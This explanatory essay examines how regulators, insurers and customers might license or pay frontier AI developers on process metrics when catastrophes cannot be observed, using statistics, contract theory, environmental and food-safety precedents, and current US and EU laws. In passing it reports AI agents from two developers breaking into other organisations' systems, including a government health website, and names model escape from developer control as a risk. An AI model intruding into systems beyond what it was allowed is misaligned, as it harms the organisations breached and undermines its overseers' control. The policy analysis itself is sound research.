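# Paying or licensing AI developers on process metrics when safety outcomes cannot be observed

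## Why AI safety outcomes are hard to observe, and what can be measured instead

Governments, insurers and large customers can all put pressure on the companies that build advanced AI systems. A government can withhold permission to release a system, and an insurer can charge a careful firm less. They want developers to prevent serious harm, but they can observe only what a developer does and how its systems perform in tests, not how much harm it has prevented. Because of this measurement problem, economists, regulators and AI researchers disagree about whether money or permission should depend on developers' practices and test results.

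A regulator might license a developer of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and find when the licence comes up for renewal three years later that no catastrophe has followed. It could base its definition of catastrophe on a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shared with members of the US Congress in 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, the government could block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts found no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths in the incident reports that leading laboratories had recently disclosed. Careful and careless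 developers would therefore all come to renewal with the same clean record.

### What a clean record can show

The simplest reason a regulator learns so little from safety outcomes is that catastrophes are rare. If a careful developer has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and a careless one has a 2 percent chance, the careful developer will get through three years without a catastrophe 99.4 percent of the time, and the careless one 94.1 percent of the time. After three years without a catastrophe, a regulator that initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careful or careless would put the chance that it is careful at about 51 percent.

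Harm may also arrive late or go unnoticed. A thief who copies a model can wait years before using it. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's briefing, OpenAI agents infiltrated an Australian Government health website in 2026, including a portal for Medicare statistics, and the government called the disclosure inadequate. If a government can be poorly informed about an intrusion into its own website, it has less reason to assume that an empty incident register means no incidents occurred. When a study claims that a treatment produced no serious events, medical reviewers who follow *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing side effects, ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the investigators followed, and for how long. An AI regulator would struggle to answer the equivalent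 questions about AI incidents.

The safety outcome is the harm that does or does not happen because of a developer's conduct, so it includes harm the developer averts, which cannot be observed. When a model refuses to help someone grow a pathogen, for example, nobody finds out whether that person would have succeeded with its help.

The regulator could try to learn more by pooling the records of the whole industry. Suppose five developers have each operated for three years without a catastrophe, which makes 15 developer-years. The risk compatible with such a record can be estimated with the "rule of three", which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained for surgeons. If the risk in each observation is p, the chance of seeing no event in n independent observations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving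 for p gives the highest risk compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 15 developer-years, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/15, or 20 percent a year for each developer, and the exact formula gives 18.1 percent.

| Record with no catastrophe | Developer-years | Rule of three | Exact upper bound, per developer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, 3 years | 3 | 100% | 63% |
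| Five developers, 3 years | 15 | 20% | 18% |
| Five developers, 20 years | 100 | 3% | 3% |
| Five developers, 60 years | 300 | 1% | 1% |

The 20 and 18 percent figures differ slightly, partly because Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut only for more than 30 observations and partly because of the choice of unit. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, recommends a binomial calculation for counts of patients and a Poisson calculation, which is used for rates over time, for patient-years. As a rate, the bound is 0.20 catastrophes per developer-year, which gives a firm an 18 percent chance of at least one in a given year. Neither figure would reassure a regulator. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury, and found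 that the data could not exclude risks of between 4 in 1,000 and 12 in 100, depending on the series. Even the smallest series must have included more than 15 patients.

The arithmetic makes two assumptions that are doubtful for AI. The first is that the 15 developer-years are independent. Developers share training methods, suppliers and staff, so a flaw in one firm's systems may well be present in the others' too. If all five firms always had the same outcome in a given year, the record would contain only three observations and the bound would return to 63 percent. The second assumption is that the annual risk is constant, but a model from three years ago is a different product from this year's. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) make a related point in *An FDA for AI?*, a study of whether the methods of the US Food and Drug Administration would suit frontier AI. Drug regulators can pool data from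 thousands of patients because the patients took the same molecule, whereas AI developers and their customers keep modifying systems in ways that change the risk.

The 20 percent figure is only the worst case that the record fails to rule out, not an estimate of how dangerous developers are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper on events that nobody has yet seen, argues that using such upper bounds in decisions for the sake of caution can backfire, and that analysts do better to state candidly everything they already know about the risk. The same problem arises in drug safety, where regulatory guidance favours the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* acknowledges that this rule can overstate the frequency of some unobserved side effects. A regulator would close the industry if it took the risk to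 be 20 percent and renew every licence if it took the risk to be zero, so a more sensible decision has to draw on information other than the count.

Drug regulators use this formula under much better conditions. A trial of 3,000 patients with no case of liver failure lowers the bound to about 1 in 1,000, and the investigators knew to check for liver damage. Carpenter and Ezell describe decades of such measurement. They argue that regulators of frontier AI may be unable to assign probabilities to the harms they can list, and that there may be other harms nobody has imagined.

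### Hidden action, and why a second signal helps

Economists call the regulator's position a hidden-action problem. A principal (here a regulator, insurer or customer) wants an agent (the developer) to make an effort that takes the agent time or money. The principal cannot see the effort, only an outcome that depends partly on effort and partly on luck, and it can reward or punish only what it sees. The agent has little reason to try if it bears none of the consequences of the outcome, but the more of them it bears, the more it is exposed to luck.

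Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when adding an imperfect signal would improve a contract that pays by outcome alone. One of his examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks. If his pay depends only on running time, he earns less when components he does not control fail. If both sides can find out which component failed, they can write a better contract, even though the employer never sees him work.

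His general answer is the informativeness principle, under which a signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about what the agent did that the outcome does not. Let a be effort, x the outcome and y the extra signal. Then y is worthless exactly when the joint probability splits into f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a), because effort then enters only through x. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), his Nobel lecture, gives the example of burglary insurance. If a householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the thief takes, the size of the loss reveals nothing more about the precautions. The insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and cover the rest of the loss.

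For AI licences, the principle favours looking at what developers do. In the earlier example of the careful and the careless developer, a clean record raised the regulator's probability that a developer was careful from 50 to 51 percent. If careful developers pass an audit 80 percent of the time and careless ones pass it 40 percent of the time, a pass raises that probability from 50 to about 67 percent, even though most people would call this a poor audit.

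A catastrophe would also be strong evidence, since it is about ten times as likely to come from the careless firm, so one option is to punish that event alone, very severely. Holmström recounts a similar scheme from the economist James Mirrlees, in which the principal punishes only extremely bad outcomes, ever more rarely and ever more harshly, and gets almost as good a result as if it could see the effort. But the scheme requires unlimited punishments, and a company can lose no more than it has, while a catastrophe might cost far more.

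Holmstrom (1979) shows that any informative signal has some value, however noisy, provided that obtaining and using it costs nothing. He notes that the theorem does not settle how much value, and that an informative signal may not improve a contract if the principal limits itself in advance to simple forms, such as step functions. A licence that a regulator either grants or refuses closely resembles a step function. His proof also relies on a shortcut that checks only small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) supplies a condition that covers large changes, which matters if a developer is tempted to drop a safety programme altogether.

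The original model's most relevant limitation for AI is that its agent has only one kind of effort to give, so he cannot neglect the job and work on the signal instead, as real firms can. Holmström himself came to believe that strong financial incentives inside firms are often best avoided.

### Indicators, payments and licences

A process metric measures what a developer does, or how its systems perform in tests, as a proxy for a safety outcome that cannot be measured. There are two kinds of process metrics for AI, and mixing them up causes much confusion.

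Governance indicators describe the developer's organisation, for example whether it has published a plan for managing catastrophic risk, how quickly it reports incidents, and how many people it employs on security. American states have begun to require such information. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a November 2026 survey by the lawyer Tam.

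Evaluation indicators come from testing an AI system. Examples are the share of harmful requests a model refuses, its score on a test of dangerous capability such as finding exploitable software flaws, and how often expert attackers get past its safeguards. Lawmakers often ask for governance and evaluation indicators together. Piper Alderman lists six duties that the Australian government proposed in November 2026. The duty to maintain and publish a safety framework would yield governance indicators, and the duty to allow independent evaluation of models would yield evaluation indicators.

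A company can have an excellent risk plan that its engineers ignore. A test result measures the system more directly but covers only the dangers that somebody thought to test. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of AI with the stress tests that financial institutions underwent before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Either sort of indicator can serve as a condition, a requirement that a developer must meet to receive a payment or to get or keep a licence. A payment is any financial reward with a condition attached, including subsidies, contracts, lower insurance premiums and reduced liability. A licence is permission to train, deploy or sell a system, and an authority can refuse, limit or withdraw it. A badly chosen indicator does more damage in a licence, because a developer can turn down a payment and carry on as before but cannot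 lawfully carry on without a licence. Such an indicator could stop a safe system or give official approval to a dangerous one. The typical worry about payments is additionality, which means whether the money produces results that would not have happened without it. The payer may end up paying for work that the developer had already planned.

The choice of instrument also determines who pays. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider and the firms that buy access to its system. In the model, audits and fines raise safety investment without public money but reduce the profits from adopting AI. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but the regulator has to fund them. The model leaves out catastrophic risk, so it doesn't show whether these instruments make catastrophes less likely. Insurers trying to price that risk would also face the regulator's problem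 that safety outcomes are hard to observe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists the frequency, predictability and novelty of losses among the factors that determine how effectively insurers reduce them, and AI catastrophes look unpromising on all three.

### Three tests of a usable proxy

Before much money or permission depends on a proxy, it should track the safety outcome and someone should be able to check it. It should also keep tracking the outcome once developers are paid or licensed based on it.

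It is hard to show that a proxy tracks AI safety outcomes, because the obvious way to validate a proxy is to compare it with outcomes. Doctors can trust a blood test for liver damage because its results have been compared with many damaged livers. With no AI catastrophes on record, nobody can show that developers with better scores cause fewer of them. Supporters of an indicator have to argue from lesser incidents, from other industries, or from a causal account of how the practice would prevent harm. These are respectable kinds of evidence, but they leave more room for error than a correlation with outcomes would.

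A regulator needs access to check what a developer does. A drug regulator can usually tell that a trial is taking place, since hospitals, funders and registries all know of it. Carpenter and Ezell set out several ways in which an AI regulator could lack such knowledge: it may see the laboratory but not all the tests, or see the original model but not a modified version, or never learn that the laboratory exists. Even drug regulation has gaps. They cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Closer oversight can take a large staff. By their count, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Holmstrom's 1979 paper shows that a principal can save money by checking at random or only after a bad outcome. Waiting for a bad outcome is little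 use when the outcome is a catastrophe, but random inspections can take place beforehand.

An indicator that passes both of those tests can fail them once people have a stake in the score, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. They may game the indicator, which means improving it without improving the outcome behind it. Holmström met this problem in his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, where he collected factory data for a planning model that would help head office allocate investment. Factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get money for their own plant. He concluded that the data could not be trusted and recommended dropping the project. Incident reports can have a similar problem, since a developer that expects punishment for what it discloses has a reason to disclose less. For this reason, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended wider limits on how the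 authorities may use what frontier AI companies volunteer about unauthorised activity. Piper Alderman points out that the government's announcement of its proposed duties did not mention these limits.

Environmental policymakers faced this problem decades before AI policymakers. Fertiliser washes off hundreds of fields into one river, and inspectors cannot tell how much came from each farm. The number of birds on a farm depends on the weather and the neighbours as well as on the farmer. Governments responded with payments for ecosystem services, which are conditional payments to people who manage land or water in ways meant to benefit the environment. Governments had to choose whether to pay for the practice or for the measured result.

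There are five main views in AI policy on what to do when nobody can observe safety outcomes. The first is to license developers on how they manage risk, as assessed by a government agency or an independent verification organisation, a private body that a government approves for the purpose. The second is to license AI systems on their test results. The third is to pay developers for safety effort. The fourth is to charge developers for harm, and perhaps for near misses, after the event. The fifth is for governments to collect the indicators without tying licences, payments or charges to them.

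## The case for licensing developers on how they manage risk

A regulator cannot measure averted catastrophes, so supporters of licensing on risk management would have it judge how well each developer manages risk. The developer would work out what could go wrong, write down what it will do about it, do it, and keep records that prove it. If the developer did this badly, the regulator would deny or revoke its permission to build or release frontier systems. Supporters prefer this to telling every developer which tests to run and which safeguards to install. They expect such rules to fail because officials know less than developers do and the technology changes faster than the rules.

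### When a regulator should ask for a plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) set out the theory in *Management-Based Regulation*, a study of American rules on food safety, chemical accidents and toxic substances. They divide a firm's work into planning, acting and producing outputs, which include harms such as pollution. Technology-based regulation applies to the acting stage and specifies equipment or procedures. Performance-based regulation limits the outputs and leaves the method to the firm. Management-based regulation applies to the planning stage, where the firm must analyse its hazards and write its own rules for controlling them, within criteria the government sets.

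Performance rules need outputs that officials can measure cheaply, or proxies that correlate well with them. Technology rules need firms that are similar and methods that change little over time. Where neither set of conditions holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management-based regulation, other things being equal. They call its benefits potential because firms may leave the public interest out of their plans or never carry the plans out.

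Meat inspection shows how such a rule works. US inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria, and plants sometimes had to ship meat before laboratory results came back. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules that require each plant to list the hazards at each stage of processing and find the points where it can control them. The plant must set a limit for each point, monitor it, plan what to do if a reading exceeds the limit, and keep records for the inspector. AI developers' published safety frameworks follow much the same sequence, with dangerous capabilities as the hazards and test thresholds as the limits.

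*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies the theory to AI. Coglianese and Crum consider a digital equivalent of fixed road barriers unrealistic and prefer a flexible leash. AI is too varied for prescriptive rules, according to *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), the Society for Risk Analysis' press release on the paper. They also expect their approach to require human oversight, just as a leash needs someone to hold it.

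Coglianese and Lazer's point about variety is stronger for AI in general than for frontier developers, which are few and use broadly similar methods. But their definition of a varied industry includes one whose technology changes quickly, even if its firms look alike at any one time. For frontier AI, the argument against prescribing techniques therefore depends mostly on the pace of change.

Firms may also not want to know what an honest plan would reveal. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, planning costs the firm C, and carrying out the plan brings it a net gain of M, which it learns only after planning. Without regulation, the firm plans if the expected gain exceeds the cost, E(M) − C > 0, and carries out the plan if M > 0.

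| Expected gain from planning, E(M) − C | Gain from carrying out the plan, M | What the regulator must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Nothing |
| Negative | Positive | Planning |
| Positive | Negative | Carrying out the plan |
| Negative | Negative | Both |

They think the last row is probably the most common. An AI developer would often be in that row, because a serious search for dangerous capabilities costs money, and acting on the findings can delay a profitable release.

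Requiring firms to act on what their planning uncovers, without also requiring them to plan, can discourage planning. In one of their examples, a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million, so planning has an expected value of $100,000. If there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm is better off not planning. Similarly, a licence that obliges developers to act on whatever dangers they find gives them a reason to find fewer. The regulator has to require the search as well, and to employ people who can tell when a search is half-hearted.

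### Why license the company

A regulator could require a plan for each model or for the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers as businesses, with model-specific requirements set within that wider scheme.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, that the law cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Most proposals instead cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from extra computation while answering, along with a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly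 have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that year. A law that referred directly to dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to investigate them, as in the $2 million example.

They also list dangers that examining a model would not uncover. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal oversight body. Two models that are harmless separately could be dangerous together if one is a capable agent and the other contains the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. American law regulates drugs largely product by product because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product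 risky overnight.

This is a good argument for making the company the licence holder, but it does not establish that there should be a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately take no position on what the law should require of the companies it covers. A spending threshold would also miss a small firm that obtains a powerful model by stealing it or by modifying one that somebody else has published.

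### What the present laws check

California's SB 53 combines both approaches. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

1. Write, publish and follow a safety framework. It has to explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it uses, how it involves outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it makes sure that staff follow these procedures.
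2. Review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons.
3. Publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises the risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them.
4. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models in use inside the company.
5. Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

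The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. But no official approves the framework, and the law does not set a level of risk above which a developer must stop.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar documents. It shortens the normal deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations, and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services where large developers must register. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition, which was the part of the Act most like a licence condition.

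Illinois's SB 315 adds the independent audits that Tam's survey describes. An auditor can check whether staff ran the tests the company promised, which readers cannot learn from the published framework.

The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it presumes to include models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a provider writes a framework and gives it to the EU's AI Office. For each model, it must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It evaluates the model, compares the results with risk tiers it set in advance, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.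 If it is not, the provider must add safeguards or hold the model back. The provider also sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release, and afterwards must monitor the model and report serious incidents. The code also requires independent outside evaluation, with exceptions.

| Law or code | What someone outside the company can check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published framework and model reports; incident reports | Duty, with fines |
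| New York, RAISE Act | Similar documents, and registration | Duty, with fines |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Compliance, through a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Duty |
| EU code of practice | Framework and model reports sent to the AI Office | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty |

None of the four is a licence. A developer that has filed its papers may release a model without waiting for anyone's consent. The EU comes nearest because, since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to restrict a model or order it off the market, as well as to fine its provider. (SB 813, a Californian proposal for private bodies to certify developers, would offer an advantage in court to those that chose to take part.)

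A licence would require developers to have their risk management plans approved in advance. Coglianese and Lazer report that Canada approved fish processors' safety plans before use, while the poorly funded US Food and Drug Administration looked at them during inspections. They expect advance approval to help where nobody can specify beforehand what an acceptable plan is, and where firms are tempted to treat planning as mere paperwork. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. A regulator could also read every plan closely, since Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US frontier developers at five to ten. The usual objection, that reading so many plans takes too much work, applies more to rules like the American workplace rule on chemical accidents, which covered more than 25,000 facilities.

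### What happened when firms had to plan

The best evidence for management-based regulation comes from American laws on toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, describe Massachusetts's 1989 law, which industry accepted to avoid outright bans. Firms had to trace how toxic chemicals moved through their plants, write a plan for using less of them, and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but they did not have to carry it out.

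Fourteen states adopted laws of this general type in the 1990s. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used the differences between states as a natural experiment, following just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and comparing those subject to planning laws with the rest. Plants under the laws cut their toxic releases by more pounds and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution at the source. A separate study, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, covered nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years and estimated that pollution-prevention programmes reduced releases by 11 to 15 percent.

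Plants report these releases themselves, and only above certain thresholds. According to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report to the US Environmental Protection Agency on the project behind Bennear's study, up to 40 percent of the decline in Massachusetts may reflect chemicals that dropped below a threshold and out of the data. The same problem could put 45 percent of facilities in the wrong quarter of a ranking by releases. The 40 percent estimate applies to the Massachusetts total, not to Bennear's comparison between states, so it weakens her result but does not overturn it. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* gives another reason for caution, because the effect of programmes that relied on monitoring depended on whether regulators could verify what plants reported.

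In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 percent of Massachusetts facilities said they had implemented at least some of the projects they identified, although the law did not require them to carry out their plans. Using less of a chemical often saves money, so these firms were in the second row of the table above, where a push to plan is enough. An AI developer that finds a dangerous capability two weeks before a launch does not have the same financial incentive to act. Bennear's result supports the claim that compulsory planning can change what firms do, but it probably overstates how much planning alone would achieve in AI.

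Food safety is a closer match, because plants had to carry out their plans as well as write them. When the Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, and 42 of these had not completed their hazard analysis. Government inspectors were in the plants continuously, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was sound. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all the plans might take up to five more years. Even so, the prevalence of *Salmonella* fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, and illness from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer call the illness figures suggestive, which is fair, since they come from before-and-after comparisons without a control group. An AI regulator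 could easily repeat the department's staffing mistake by hiring people who can confirm that a test took place but not that it was the right test.

Coglianese himself, writing with Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concludes that the approach's results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for it to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

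### A code without sanctions

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the standard cautionary example of plans that nobody enforces. The main US trade association for chemical makers launched it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members accepted six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to verify. By the time of the first large study of the programme, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

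King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme's members became cleaner. They collected emissions data for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each facility's emissions with the normal level for a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry that year. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members in the main comparisons. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they are cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up its members' improvement.

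Responsible Care may still have done some good. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and non-members began cutting theirs faster after 1990, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

Later studies complicate the verdict, and one of them looked at accidents, which are a better parallel to AI catastrophes than routine emissions are. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Safer firms might have been more likely to join the self-regulation program, so the study used only the differences in membership that came from regulatory pressure over pollution, assuming that this pressure did not itself affect accidents at individual plants. It estimated that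 membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 percent. Comparing members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100 plants. It is encouraging that both methods found fewer accidents among members, but the second estimate is less than a quarter of the first, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

The same researchers found the opposite for pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimates that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. The results may differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while emissions mostly harm other people. If so, an AI developer might guard against the theft of its models better than against their misuse.

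Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which compared 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010, found no statistically significant effect on accidents, though accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest effect. King and Lenox point to nuclear power as the more successful case. The industry's safety institute twice passed its findings on a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which once ordered a shutdown. In a later Tuck School of Business essay, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King also names outside coercion and impartial evaluation as features of programmes that work. The evidence therefore favours a licence over a voluntary framework, because a regulator that can withdraw permission has the sanction that Responsible Care lacked.

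### A plan that its author can weaken

If a regulator judges a developer against the developer's own plan, the easiest way to comply is to promise less. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Under version 3.0, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and it relied more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

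SB 53 permits this sort of change as long as the developer publishes the new framework with its reasons, and from then on the state can hold the developer only to the new text. Fines for breaking the framework may even make frameworks weaker. Before SB 53, a company that made an ambitious pledge risked only embarrassment, but now its lawyers will advise against any promise that it might one day want to break.

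Supporters reply that the state can set minimum standards for every plan. The Department of Agriculture did this for meat, adding its own limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to the plans that plants wrote. An AI regulator could require outside testing before release or a certain level of protection against theft, and it could require its approval for any change that weakens a licensed plan. A common minimum would also partly answer Anthropic's argument, since its American rivals would have to stop in the same circumstances, though it would not bind rivals outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

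This reply is persuasive for matters like security, where experts broadly agree on good practice. It is much weaker for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, which is the most important decision. The department could set a limit for *Salmonella* because laboratories can count it and doctors know what it does to people, but no one has comparable knowledge about a score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that as the government's criteria become more specific, firms lose the flexibility that justified the approach. With enough minimum standards, the regulator would again be prescribing technique.

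### Did governance ratings predict the incidents of 2026?

If good risk management prevents harm, developers rated better at it should have fewer incidents. The best-known ratings are in the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers received a D or D−.

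Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the top grade, were also the two that disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. This is more likely to be because they run some of the most capable agents, test them hard and publish what goes wrong than because good governance is dangerous. If such incidents happened at two of the eight companies at random, the chance that they would be the two with the top grade is 1 in 28, but if only the three highest-graded companies had agents able to do this, the chance rises to 1 in 3. The pattern also depends on which incidents are counted. Including the sexualised images of real people that xAI's Grok produced around the start of the year would add a company with a D.

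One year of data on eight companies could not settle the question, even with perfect reporting. Suppose that a grade of C or better halves a company's yearly chance of an incident, from 40 to 20 percent, and that incidents at different companies are independent. There would still be a 26 percent chance that the proportion of companies with an incident was at least as high among the three better-rated companies as among the other five. A regulator could learn more by examining each incident to see whether the developer's framework had foreseen that kind of failure and whether its staff had followed the plan.

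## The case for licensing AI systems on test results

A developer can write a sensible safety plan, follow it fully and still release a dangerous model. People who would rather license AI systems than their developers think this is the main weakness of judging developers on how they manage risk. In American meat plants, laboratory counts of *Salmonella* were needed to show whether safety plans were making the meat cleaner. Supporters of test-based licences want similar evidence for AI. Before a model went on sale, testers would try to make it help build a weapon, break into a network or escape its operators' control, and the regulator would use the results to decide whether to license it.

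Tests can catch honest mistakes as well as dishonesty. A company that misjudges its model will write a sincere but mistaken risk report, and an auditor will confirm that its staff followed the procedure. A good test could still expose the danger. Every model can also be given the same test, even if the companies that develop them organise their work differently.

### How approval regulation works

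Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as selling a product, and uses the data to decide whether the firm may take it. Requiring firms to report test results is not enough on its own. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required some developers to report theirs, but it did not make release depend on the results.

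A regulator's power to refuse approval changes what firms do long before it makes any decision. The regulator probably sets a higher bar for release than a firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Carpenter and Ezell say that most of the cost comes from these experiments, not from the agency's decision. A drug company also has a reason to behave well because its newest products earn the most and all of them must pass the same regulator. This incentive should carry over to frontier developers, which depend heavily on their latest models.

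Other features of drug approval are harder to apply to AI. Developers keep modifying their models, so the law has to define which changes require a new test. Drug regulators can also withdraw a product after approval. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Regulators can therefore keep such a model out of circulation only by refusing approval before its release.

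The regulator must also decide how much doubt it will accept and who bears the burden of proof. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models but also fails 10 percent of safe ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is dangerous after each result. The table compares two rules. Under the first, the developer must show that this chance is below 1 percent, which suits a regulator that considers releasing a dangerous model 99 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Under the second, the government must show that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous.

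| Evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous | Developer must show less than 1% | Government must show more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | Refuse | Release |
| One pass | 2.4% | Refuse | Release |
| Two independent passes | 0.5% | Release | Release |
| One fail | 47% | Refuse | Release |
| Two independent fails | 88% | Refuse | Refuse |

The same test leads to opposite decisions depending on who bears the burden of proof. A model that has passed once stays off the market if the developer must prove it safe, while a model that has failed once goes on sale if the government must prove it unsafe. People debating the quality of tests can easily overlook the burden of proof, though it may matter more.

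### The proposals in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier models at the start of December 2026. They are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from two House Democrats and a House Republican, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes the draft that Anthropic circulated in October.

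| Proposal | Who tests | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Lack of government approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Failure to meet government safety standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | A government order, but no binding federal safety standards |
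| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A court order that the government must obtain |

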